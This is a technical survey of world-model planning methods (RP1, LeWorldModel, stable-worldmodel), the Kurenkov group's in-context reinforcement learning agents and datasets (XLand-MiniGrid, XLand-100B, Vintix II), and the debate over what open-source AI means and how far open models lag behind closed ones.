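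On Push-T, aiming for nearby pictures alone gave a success rate of only 30%. The rest of the gain came from making the planner prefer paths that stay within one recording. Whole-picture distance gives too much weight to whatever takes up the most space, which is often the robot's arm. In nine robot tasks with objects, moving only the hand by 5 cm increased this distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object out of place. A planner can then get a good score by putting the arm in the right position and ignoring the object. Following a recorded push avoids this because the arm and the object move together. The method needs recordings that cover the route, so it cannot lead an agent through unvisited parts of the maze.

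*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) takes a different approach and trains a second, coarser world model to propose intermediate targets for the first.

### Planning with fewer predictions

Sommer and Schilling, who work at Pantheon Industries, replaced both the distance score and the search method. They used recordings to train a network, the critic, to estimate how many steps remain between a state and the goal. This puts something like $\hat V$ back into the score. Then they trained a second network to improve plans, starting from one in which every action is zero. The network takes as input the critic's estimate for the plan's predicted end state and how that estimate would change with each action. It outputs a correction to the whole sequence, and the process repeats a few times to produce the final plan.

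This system, RP1, needs 9 rollouts per decision where the cross-entropy method used 9,000. The table shows how often each planner succeeded with LeWorldModel.

| Task | Cross-entropy, plain distance | Cross-entropy, critic | RP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Reacher, strict version | 80.3% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
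| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0% | 77.7% | 85.3% |

The two middle columns differ only in the scoring rule. On distant TwoRoom goals, the critic alone raised success from 13.3% to 73.0%, which is good evidence that the scoring rule was the main problem there. But on Reacher, the cross-entropy method did worse with the critic. The Cube results overstate how well every planner did, because an agent that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the 25-step tests. RP1 achieved 83% of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the cross-entropy method with the critic achieved about 55%.

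The thousandfold saving also needs some qualification. A graphics chip can calculate many rollouts at once, so RP1 was only 13 times faster for a single planner and 67 times faster when 50 planners shared a chip. Sommer and Schilling took the figure of 9,000 rollouts from earlier work and did not test how far they could reduce it before success fell. Another learned planner, L2O-MPC, used 256 rollouts and reached 92.7% on the distant TwoRoom goals, but did badly on Cube. Developers also have to retrain RP1 for every new world model and goal distance, whereas the cross-entropy method works with a new model immediately.

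Sommer and Schilling trained RP1 on recordings but chose its final version by testing candidates in the simulator. This is common. They cite a 2022 paper by Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov on why the amount of testing matters.

### Errors that a planner exploits

Sommer and Schilling examined RP1's failures on Cube and found that the planner was exploiting an error in the world model. In some plans, the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway.

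Any planner that picks the action sequence with the best predicted score tends to pick one whose score the model has overestimated. Suppose 300 sequences are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random, normally distributed amount. On average, the highest estimate is nearly 3 standard deviations too high, compared with about 1.5 for ten sequences. A model with a small average error can therefore still mislead a planner badly, and searching more sequences makes the overestimate larger. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that the search can drift toward kinds of action unlike those in the training data, where the model's errors are likely to be largest.

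One remedy is to train the model on its own failures. Sommer and Schilling let RP1 act in the simulator, added the results to the training data, then trained the world model further and retrained the planner. Success on the 25-step Cube test rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. False grasps became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling could not say when the problem would come back.

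Another option is to let the planner choose only among sensible actions. Alrasheed and colleagues used a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns pictures and a written instruction into robot movements, to propose eight actions. The planner then picked the one with the best result predicted by the world model. This raised success from 65% to 77% on 16 tasks. With only eight plausible candidates, the planner has few chances to exploit the world model's errors, which may partly explain the improvement.

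### Reading the rules

A more radical way to avoid a learned model's errors is to use the environment's source code instead. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulated environments and asked it to write a program that acts well in them. Codex could test each program, study the failures and revise it. They call the source code a "readable world model", though it isn't learned from data and is closer to the hand-written rules of a classical planner.

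On 15 of 16 tasks, the programs did better than standard reinforcement learning without a model. One of these tasks, DoorKey, is much like the room with the key and the locked door. Codex needed 1,789 steps of experience to write a program that succeeded at least 80% of the time, while DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, needed 400,000 steps to reach that rate. This comparison doesn't count what GPT-6 Astra had already learned about programming and perhaps about these well-known tests.

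Access to the source code mattered less than the paper's title implies. When Zhang and colleagues withheld it and gave Codex only a description of each task, its programs still succeeded every time on DoorKey and three similar puzzles. Across the 16 tasks, access improved the score on eight, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. It helped most when Codex worked from recordings with few complete successes. In one set of simulated kitchen tasks, access raised the average score from 41 to 96 out of 100.

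The programs were weaker at movements that need fine control. On nine tests of simulated running and hopping from recorded data, they averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best conventional method. Small changes to a task could also make them fail. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed the agent's field of view in DoorKey from seven squares to five, success fell from 100% to zero, although Codex restored it with a single revision.

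Codex does the reasoning before the program runs. The finished program may remember what it has seen, but in the examples Zhang and colleagues print, it follows fixed rules and does not compare predicted futures, so it is a policy, not a planning system. The approach also requires an environment with readable source code, which a real kitchen does not have.

### stable-worldmodel and unfamiliar situations

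These methods are hard to compare because research groups tend to write their own software. PLDM and DINO-WM, for instance, have separate implementations of TwoRoom that differ in well over a hundred places. To address this, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced a free library of shared tools in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, and a fuller paper followed in May.

The library gives researchers a common way to record data, run simulated environments, search for actions and measure success. The first version had 16 environments. The library includes tested versions of the cross-entropy method and other planners, which work with any world model that can score a sequence of actions. Researchers keep their own training code. They can change one property of an environment at a time, such as the colour of an object, its size or the friction of a surface. Sommer and Schilling, an outside group,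 have already used the library's tests for RP1.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, May 2026) compares five methods that learned from the same recordings. On the Push-T task, LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%. A reactive policy that imitated the recordings reached 75%. On the Cube task, the same kind of policy reached 84%, ahead of LeWorldModel's 72% and just behind DINO-WM's 86%. Planning may add little when good demonstrations are available and the goals resemble them.

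TD-MPC2 scored only 12% on Push-T and 4% on Cube. It normally collects new experience as it learns, and this corrects its model where the planner goes wrong. Maes and colleagues suspect that, with only fixed recordings to learn from, it chose actions unlike any in the data and its model mispredicted their results.

The scores also depend heavily on where the goals come from. In the February paper, DINO-WM reached 94% of Push-T goals taken from expert demonstrations but only 12% of those from random movements. In the May tests, prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail, because errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in unfamiliar conditions.

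Small changes in appearance can be just as damaging. LeWorldModel and PLDM each solved 50.8% of a harder set of Push-T problems in the normal colours, but 6% when the background colour changed. The background does not affect how the block moves, so the failure probably starts in the encoder, which turns the unfamiliar picture into a misleading latent state. Changing the shape of the pusher, which can affect how it moves the block, made no difference to PLDM's results.

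The two papers differ on how fragile DINO-WM is. The February paper compares a success rate of 94% under normal conditions with rates between 4% and 20% after various changes. The May paper repeats most of the low figures but gives the normal rate as 20%. With that baseline, changing the pusher's colour reduces success from 20% to 18%, instead of from 94% to 18%. Most likely, the February baseline used the easier expert goals and the changed versions did not. If so, DINO-WM struggled much more with unfamiliar goals than with unfamiliar colours.

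## The Kurenkov group's earlier work on adaptive agents

Each world model in those tests learned a single environment, and a different environment would require new recordings and more training. Before the launch, Kurenkov and his regular colleagues worked mainly on agents that adapt to an unfamiliar task while attempting it. They also released much of the software and data needed for this research.

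In 2022 Kurenkov, Alexander Nikulin and Denis Tarasov all worked at Tinkoff, a Russian bank now called T-Bank. By 2024 Kurenkov and Nikulin were at AIRI, and three papers from 2024 and 2025 list mostly AIRI researchers but credit the work to dunnolab. This makes it more likely that dunnolab and AIRI's Adaptive Agents group had mostly the same members. The 2026 paper on the agent Vintix II lists Kurenkov and several colleagues under "AXXX" instead of AIRI. It is unclear whether AXXX is a new employer, a new name or a placeholder.

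### Free software and a large dataset

CORL is a library of programs for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings and cannot try anything out. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) put each method in a single file so that a newcomer can read the whole program from top to bottom. Their version of the Decision Transformer method takes 540 lines, whereas the original code fills more than ten files. This approach duplicates a lot of code.

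They also published a comparison of ten methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, so a researcher with a new method can use these figures without rebuilding the older methods. One of the ten, CQL, did badly on most tasks with the settings its inventors recommended. EDAC averaged 93 points on simulated running and hopping, where 100 is roughly an expert's score, but 0 in mazes where it had to steer a four-legged robot. ReBRAC had the best overall average, 76 points, compared with 62 for the next best. Tarasov also led the work on ReBRAC, so an outside check of that result would be useful, and the single-file code makes one fairly easy.

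The group's next tool addressed a shortage of training tasks. To learn to adapt to new tasks, an agent needs to practise on thousands of different ones. DeepMind trained an agent called Ada this way, but a single training run took five weeks, and DeepMind has not released XLand, the simulated world it used.

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) offered a free and much simpler alternative made of grid rooms. Each task has a goal and a set of rules, and the agent normally sees neither. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent then has to place beside a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it can no longer reach the goal in that attempt. The library includes several million such tasks, each with up to 18 rules.

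It can also simulate millions of steps per second on a single graphics chip, and tens of millions on several. Training an agent is slower, at close to six million steps per second on several chips, so a trillion steps would take about two days. Ada needed more than a week on 64 of Google's chips for 25 billion steps, so a trillion would have taken over 40 weeks, although Ada's world was far richer.

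Speed alone did not solve the problem. When Nikulin and colleagues trained a standard adaptive agent for a trillion steps on the hardest set of tasks, it still performed poorly. Even on the simplest set, it did much worse on types of goal that were absent from its training. At least four other projects, including Stoix and ARLBench, have nevertheless built on the library.

In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used the simulator to record agents learning 28,876 different tasks. The dataset contains 113 billion steps from 2.5 billion attempts. Collecting it took 50,000 hours of graphics-chip time, equivalent to running eight chips continuously for almost nine months. Most university groups could not afford to produce such a dataset, but the compressed files take up only 326 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk.

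Earlier datasets had far fewer tasks than XLand-100B. The public JAT dataset has 157, and DeepMind's unreleased Gato dataset has 596. Both contain mostly expert behavior, whereas XLand-100B records agents as they improve, which matters for the methods the group wanted to study.

To save time, Nikulin and colleagues first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the goals and rules visible. They then hid this information and recorded the agent as they trained it further on one task at a time. In many of the recordings, the agent therefore performs fairly well from the start and improves less than it might have. Every grid also has just one room.

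XLand-MiniGrid and the code for XLand-100B have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use and change them. The XLand-100B data has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0) that also allows commercial use, but anyone who publishes an adapted version has to credit the source and share it on the same terms.

### Learning from a record of past attempts

The group's adaptive agents use in-context reinforcement learning, so they improve from a record of their attempts while their weights stay fixed. Much of this work uses algorithm distillation, a DeepMind method that trains a network to imitate how another agent learns (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*).

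They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first random moves to skilled behaviour. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict each next action in these records. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

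where $n$ counts the tasks and $t$ the steps. The history $h_{t-1}$ contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $a_t$ is what the recorded agent did next. If the transformer gave that action a probability of 0.5, the step adds 0.69 to the total. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

This formula trains the transformer to predict the recorded agents' actions, not to collect reward. But those agents were improving, so the transformer can predict their later actions well only if it learns how they changed in response to experience. When it then controls an agent itself, its predictions become the actions, and the same pattern of improvement should continue on a task absent from the records.

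One of DeepMind's tests, Dark Room, shows how this works. The agent starts in the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 steps per attempt. On each step, it can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. It observes its position but not which square gives a reward of 1.

Suppose the rewarded square is two columns to the right of the centre and two rows down. At first the record is empty, so the transformer wanders like a beginner. On step 11 it happens to enter the rewarded square, earns a reward of 1 and wanders off again. When the second attempt starts, the record shows where it earned the reward. In the training data, agents with a record like this tended to go back, so the transformer now gives a higher probability to moves right and down. After a few more attempts, with its weights unchanged, it goes straight there in four moves and stays, collecting 17 rewards in the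 20 steps.

This depends on the transformer's input covering enough of the past and on its training data showing improvement. In a version of the task with a hidden key and door, the agent became nearly optimal only when its input covered two to four whole attempts. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer only on expert play, it mostly failed to explore or improve. Given a record of mediocre attempts, it continued at about that level, while the transformer trained on learning histories kept improving.

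The transformer can learn faster than the agents it imitates. If the researchers keep only every tenth attempt from each history, the recorded agent appears to improve ten times as quickly, and the transformer copies that faster improvement. But the method has trouble with long tasks, because several whole attempts have to fit into the record at once.

XLand-100B was a much harder test. On the simpler of its two datasets, Algorithm Distillation's score rose from about 0.28 to 0.40 over 500 attempts at new tasks, while the agents recorded in the dataset had finished with an average of 0.92 on their own tasks. On the main dataset, Algorithm Distillation did well on tasks with few rules but got worse as the chains of rules grew longer, even on tasks it had trained on.

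Nikulin and colleagues also tried the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPT takes a set of past steps from a task, in any order, and predicts what an expert would do in the current situation. It failed to adapt even on the simplest tasks, probably because the agent sees only part of the grid. The group later found a way to make DPT work elsewhere.

### New actions

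An agent trained by Algorithm Distillation can adapt to a new goal, but its list of actions is fixed. The last layer of its network gives one probability for each action, so the third output might always mean "left". Adding an action requires a new last layer and more training. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) showed in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* that the agent does worse even when the same actions are put in a different order.

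Their alternative, Headless-AD, has no such layer. It represents each action by a random list of numbers and draws new lists at every training step. The network outputs its own list, and the agent usually picks the action whose list is most similar. Because the numbers have no meaning by themselves, the network has to infer from the record what each action does. It also receives the full set of available actions at the start.

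Sinii and colleagues trained it on problems with 4 to 20 slot machines, where the agent has to find out which machine pays best. With 50 machines it scored 1.02, on a scale where random choice gets 0 and Thompson sampling, a classic algorithm for this problem, gets 1. Without the list of available actions, the score dropped to 0.55.

They also used a grid like Dark Room in which each action was a sequence of three small moves, giving 125 possible actions. After training on 50 of them, the network succeeded in 87% of attempts on average across several action sets, including sets made up entirely of new actions. These are still toy problems, and Sinii and colleagues warn that an agent that learns what an action does by trying it could cause harm outside a simulator. The code for Headless-AD is public.

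### From 87 tasks to 209

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) tried to get a single network to adapt across very different simulated machines. They trained it on 87 tasks in four domains: moving simulated bodies, handling objects with a robot arm, using two robot hands and controlling industrial equipment.

Recording real learning histories for all of these would have been expensive, so they produced artificial ones. They took an agent that could already do the task, mixed its actions with random ones and gradually reduced the random share:

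$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(s) + \varepsilon\,u$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the skilled agent's action and $u$ is a random one. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a skilled push of 0.8 and a random push of −0.4 combine into a recorded push of 0.2. As $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0, the recording looks like an agent learning, although no learning took place. Vintix then trained on these recordings using Algorithm Distillation.

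On tasks from its training, Vintix started with an empty record and improved until it almost matched the skilled agents the group calls demonstrators. It beat two earlier multi-task agents, JAT and REGENT, on the two domains they shared. This comparison somewhat favours Vintix, because Polubarov and colleagues counted its score only after it had finished adapting. They took the other agents' scores from published papers.

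Vintix also coped with small changes, such as 10% more or less gravity, though it needed more attempts. New tasks were much harder. It reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door with the robot arm and 31% at opening a door inwards with two hands. It did no better than random actions at picking an object out of a bin, and worse than random with a kettle. The paper concludes that Vintix cannot yet handle significantly new tasks.

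Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, responded with more data, a larger network and a different method.

| | Vintix | Vintix II |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 87 | 209 |
| Domains | 4 | 10 |
| Recorded steps | 223 million | 710 million |
| Network weights | 300 million | 928 million |
| Longest record, in steps | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Method | Algorithm Distillation | DPT |

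DPT had never worked well for robots, whose actions are amounts of force or movement instead of choices from a short list. Suppose a robot can go round an obstacle on either side. A network that has to give a single best guess may settle on the average of left and right, which leads straight into the obstacle. Vintix II avoids this with flow matching, a technique that many image generators also use. It starts from a random action $x_0$ and moves it towards a good one in small steps. Training blends the random action with the demonstrator's action $a^\star$ and teaches the network $v$ which way to go:

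$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^\star \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert v(h, x_t, t) - (a^\star - x_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is what the transformer has extracted from the record and the current observation, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. If $x_0$ is −1 and $a^\star$ is 3, the network should output 4 at every point between them. Depending on the random action it starts from, the robot may go left or right, but it seldom goes straight ahead.

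Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II on 46 tasks that they had kept out of training. In one version of the test, the agent received up to 2,500 steps of a demonstrator's play. A score of 100% means that it did as well as the demonstrator, and 0% means that it did no better than random actions. These are the four domains with the best results:

| Domain | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (driving) | 102% | Road layouts |
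| ControlGym (control problems) | 100% | Three simulated systems |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 92% | A mixed climate for familiar types of building |
| CityLearn (energy in homes) | 78% | The last two months of a simulated year |

Vintix II scored 63 percentage points higher than Vintix and 8 points higher than REGENT on new robot-arm tasks. It scored 17 points higher than Vintix on two-handed tasks. Vintix had failed at new tasks like these. The comparison with REGENT is only approximate because the two teams used different demonstrators for some tasks and different rules for placing the targets.

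But 20 of the 46 "unseen" tasks closely resemble the training tasks. The 11 in SinerGym, the 4 in CityLearn and the 5 in the industrial domain change only the weather, the month or one setting of the simulator. High scores on them are good evidence that Vintix II can adjust to changed conditions, which is valuable for something like a building's heating, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a new skill.

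The robot-arm and two-handed tasks are a better test of that. When Vintix II started with an empty record, it did about as well as with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, but clearly worse in these two. So it depended more on demonstrations when the task was really new. Polubarov and colleagues similarly conclude that such agents are good at using what they know but limited at exploring. Some researchers think the robot-arm test is unrealistic without extra information, which would partly excuse the result.

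In four of the ten domains, Vintix II almost matched the demonstrators on training tasks in its first attempt. It had little to learn there by trial and error and probably only needed to identify the task.

The network also needs an input and output of the right shape for the machine it controls. One of the two-handed test tasks had a shape missing from the training data, so the agent could not attempt it, and Polubarov and colleagues scored it as zero. For the same reason, Vintix II cannot move to an entirely new domain without more training.

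More data might help. Vintix II was trained on less than one recorded step per weight, while research on language models suggests about 20 tokens per weight. If the same ratio applied to agents, the group would need about 18.6 billion steps, 26 times what it has. XLand-100B is larger, but all its steps come from one kind of grid world. Nobody has established the right ratio for agents, and Polubarov and colleagues call for research on it.

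The group released the data for the first Vintix along with its tools for collecting more, and the Vintix II paper presents the larger dataset as another open release. This lets outsiders check the results, which so far come from the group's own tests.

### Learning actions from video

Online video could provide far more data than any simulator, but it does not record the forces or commands behind each movement. Latent action learning is an attempt to infer them. One network summarizes the change between two successive frames as a list of numbers, called the latent action. A second network must predict the later frame from the earlier one and this list. If only a robot arm moves, the latent action will mostly describe what the arm did.

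Real videos also contain distractions, such as people walking past and cameras shaking. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such distractions in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, using four simulated bodies in front of moving backgrounds. The standard method, LAPO, did worse than imitating the few recordings that included the true actions. Its latent actions described the background as well as the body, because both help to predict the next frame.

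Nikulin and colleagues made several changes to LAPO. For example, their version, LAOM, predicts a compressed summary of the next frame instead of every pixel. By one measure, LAOM was eight times better than LAPO at capturing the true actions, but the agents trained with it only about doubled their scores. Using some recordings with true actions from the start of training was much simpler and helped more. Researchers need these recordings anyway, to translate latent actions into real commands at the end. When Nikulin and colleagues did this with true actions for 2.5% of the data, the agents reached 44% of the score they would have had with true actions for all of it.

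This result is useful in practice because a robotics group can often label a few recordings but not thousands. It is less encouraging for learning from online videos of people. After training on three of the simulated bodies, LAOM controlled the fourth no better than an agent that had only imitated the fourth's labelled recordings. Nikulin and colleagues also used the true actions to choose each method's settings. Ordinary video does not include those actions, so the scores are probably close to the best these methods could do.

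### Whether these agents plan

By design, all these agents are policies, though like the chess network that moves without searching, they could have learned to plan internally.

The agents' behaviour gives little sign of planning. If the reward in Dark Room moved to another square, an agent trained by Algorithm Distillation would have to come across the new square before its record gave it a reason to return. This is much faster than retraining, but it is still trial and error, whereas a planner only needs the new reward in its model. The agents' trouble with long chains of rules in XLand-100B is further evidence against planning, since looking ahead should help most on those tasks. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that plans would also fail if it had not yet discovered the rules.

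Vintix II is especially unlikely to plan. The original DPT recorded the situation that each action led to, but Polubarov and colleagues left this out because it made no difference to performance. They also shuffled the recorded steps during training, so the record shows which actions earned a reward in which situations but contains no direct information about what happened next. A network that used its record to predict the results of its actions should have performed worse without that information.

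Vintix II refines each action in several steps, without predicting the action's results. RP1 also refines its plans, but it adjusts a whole sequence of actions using predictions of where they lead. Polubarov and colleagues also found that the Vintix II network's choices for a given situation become more alike as the record grows. This suggests that the network's uncertainty about which task it faces is falling, which can also happen in a purely reactive agent.

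The first Vintix and DeepMind's original agents are harder to judge because they learned from records that keep the steps in order, so they could have learned to predict results. Researchers could look for such predictions inside each network and check whether suppressing them changes the next action, much as Nainani and colleagues did with rhymes.

To build a planner, the group would need to add a world model and a search method. The world model would have to correct its predictions from the record as it goes, because the rules of a new task may differ from anything in training. The Vintix II paper cites work by Rimon and colleagues (2024) and by Son, Lee and Kim (2025) that combines world models and planning with agents that adapt to new tasks.

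The group already has much of the necessary data. The recordings for the first Vintix include the situation after every action, and XLand-100B keeps complete histories in order. Both include many bad moves as well as good ones, which is useful because a planner must also predict the results of actions it rejects. LAOM contains a network that predicts what follows from an action, although the group uses it only in training.

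XLand-MiniGrid would be a good test for such a planner because a wrong action can make a goal unreachable for the rest of the attempt. A planner that had seen a rule at work once could predict the action's result and avoid the mistake. An ordinary adaptive agent might fail several attempts before it stopped making the same mistake.

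## What "open" means and whether an open community can rival closed laboratories

The Kurenkov group has released papers, code, weights and data, and each of these lets outsiders do something different. AI researchers use "open" for all four, and also for the way a project admits members and makes decisions:

- A paper explains a method, though seldom in enough detail for others to repeat the work exactly.
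- Code lets others run the method. Some developers publish the program that trains the model, and others only the much simpler one that runs it.
- Weights let others use the finished model or train it further, but reveal little about how the developer made it.
- Training data shows what the model learned from.
- Open membership lets outsiders join the work, and open decision-making gives them a say in what the project does next.

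Suppose a team reports that its planner solved 90% of a set of mazes. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the test, but they need the training data to check whether the planner learned from recordings of the same mazes. Having the weights and data doesn't give outsiders a say in whether the team should keep working on mazes.

### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software. That definition centres on source code, the text that programmers write and edit. It fits neural networks badly because nobody writes their weights by hand, and reading the weights explains very little.

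OSI therefore released a separate definition for AI in late 2024, after two years of consultation. According to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024), people must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that developers must release the weights without restricting who may use them or for what purpose. They must also release the code.

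OSI is less strict about data. Developers can keep some of it private, but they must provide "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An article on All Things Open defends this compromise on legal grounds. European Union law, for example, has exceptions that let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. A stricter rule would also exclude any model trained on medical records. In its FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OSI argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

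Cassel (2024) reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that at least 20 organisations had endorsed the definition by December 2024, but many free-software advocates disliked it. Two early critics were Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software. Neither had changed their mind when FOSS Force (2025) asked them a year later. FOSS Force also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote, "It's terrible. It allows for secret training data and mechanisms." The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, thought OSI had moved too early. It argued that with so few systems to study in 2024, OSI was likely to accept whatever the first developers happened to be doing.

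Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes free software, wanted a much stricter rule. According to *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (geofft, 2025), they proposed that Debian not count a model as free if its training data or simulator was private, or if the original training program was missing.

The critics are right that a description of data is a poor substitute for the data, because nobody can search a description for test questions. The legal argument for the compromise is also much weaker in planning research than in language modelling. A group that records agents in its own simulator usually owns the recordings and can publish them, as Nikulin and colleagues did with XLand-100B. A community working mainly in simulation could therefore meet even Debian's proposed rule, although the copyright problem would return if the community began training on online video.

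### Cases from 2026

Mistral, a French company, put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a release of the weights and a compressed version, with a detailed technical report to follow. Anyone may use the model, change it and pass it on, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. That restriction alone probably puts the model outside OSI's definition. It also matters in practice, because the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, so most people could only use it through a hosting company.

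Amazon (2026) calls its model Ergo "fully open-weights", a term that does not cover training data or training code. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warned businesses of trade-offs in the licence. Amazon also prominently reports results from its own internal tests, so outsiders can run Ergo but cannot verify those scores.

This is normal for well-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. Some models outside that group are more open. A Swiss public consortium, for instance, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

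The American nonprofit Ai2 is more open still. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small language models on 30 November 2026, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), Ai2 released the training data, code, test results and 1,707 checkpoints, copies of the weights from different points in training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model acquired an ability and what data it was training on at the time.

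Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024, publishes its work while it is in progress. In August 2026 it started training a language model with 535 billion weights, and anyone could follow the run on a public dashboard. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin provides the weights, checkpoints, data recipe and code. The team also published a prediction of the result before training finished, so it could not hide a bad forecast. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that the outcome of an earlier run was within 1% of the team's published prediction.

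But Marin's decision-making may be less open than its files. Outsiders can join the public discussion, but Open Athena, the nonprofit behind the project, employs all the full-time engineers. EleutherAI is closer to what most people would call an open community. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, where newcomers could read the discussions and offer to help.

An organisation can also give its members control without building any models. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, Schneider (2026) describes founding the Inference Cooperative to run AI models for users. He chose this part of the business because it needs little money at the start and its costs grow with use. Members of such a cooperative could own the service without knowing how someone else trained the model.

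### The gap between open and closed models

Comparing scores from different years is difficult, because developers of tests keep making them harder. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoids this by using one index for all models and measuring the gap in days. If $O(t)$ is the best open-weight score on day $t$ and $C(u)$ is the best score of any publicly available closed model on day $u$, the lag is

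$$L(t) = t - \min\{u : C(u) \ge O(t)\}$$

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

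Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind closed models at release. Mozilla estimates that the usual gap is about four months. The true gap is probably larger, because closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

A few months can make a big difference when models improve this quickly. Amazon published a detailed comparison with Ergo, and these are the best scores in it for each type of model:

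| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working by typed commands) | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's internal programming tasks) | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal long tasks) | 20.5 | 72.6 |

Open models have caught up with closed ones on some tests and are far behind on others. The gap is widest on the longest tasks, where an agent has to keep many steps in order. Of the five tests, this is the closest to planning in the broad sense. Open models are improving quickly on these tasks, but closed models have also improved a lot. Ergo scored 20.5, while the better of the two closed models from the previous generation scored 7.3.

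The answer can therefore depend heavily on the choice of test. By Mozilla's count, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index on 1 September. By the end of October, KIberblick was reporting that the leading open models it listed scored 32 and the closed leader 59. Newer closed models probably account for part of the change, but the index had also moved to a new version with different tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against relying on one set of tests because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era."

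These figures are also mostly about companies. Moonshot and Amazon release weights but are not open communities, and a project that also publishes its data and methods has more trouble matching closed models. One such project, Marin, released a smaller model called Snowball in October. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, which are behind the best closed models.

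### The case for an open alternative

Whatever Kurenkov and his colleagues wrote in their announcement, the case for an open alternative seems to need four premises:

1. Closed laboratories withhold knowledge that other researchers need.
2. Volunteers can coordinate useful research.
3. Progress in planning does not depend mainly on computing power.
4. Results that start out open will stay open.

### What closed laboratories withhold

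Closed laboratories withhold the weights of their best models, the data, and much of the method. For example, OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and DeepMind never released the XLand environment or the Gato dataset.

Feuer's account of Snowball shows how this slows outsiders down. Marin's team found very little good public data for reinforcement learning, and the free software for it was less mature than what the leading laboratories use. Other new companies bought private datasets from brokers and hired engineers to write their own software. Marin, with nonprofit funding, chose to build everything in public. Its lag of nine to fifteen months roughly indicates how much that choice delays it, though differences in money and staff must account for some of the lag.

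The main objection is that planning researchers may already have most of the knowledge they need. DeepMind published MuZero's method, the Dreamer and TD-MPC2 papers explain theirs, and the published details of the LeWorldModel experiments include even the number of sequences sampled in each round. When these planners fail, the cause is usually a problem with no known solution, such as how to score progress towards a distant goal. A closed laboratory might have a solution, but there is no evidence that any does.

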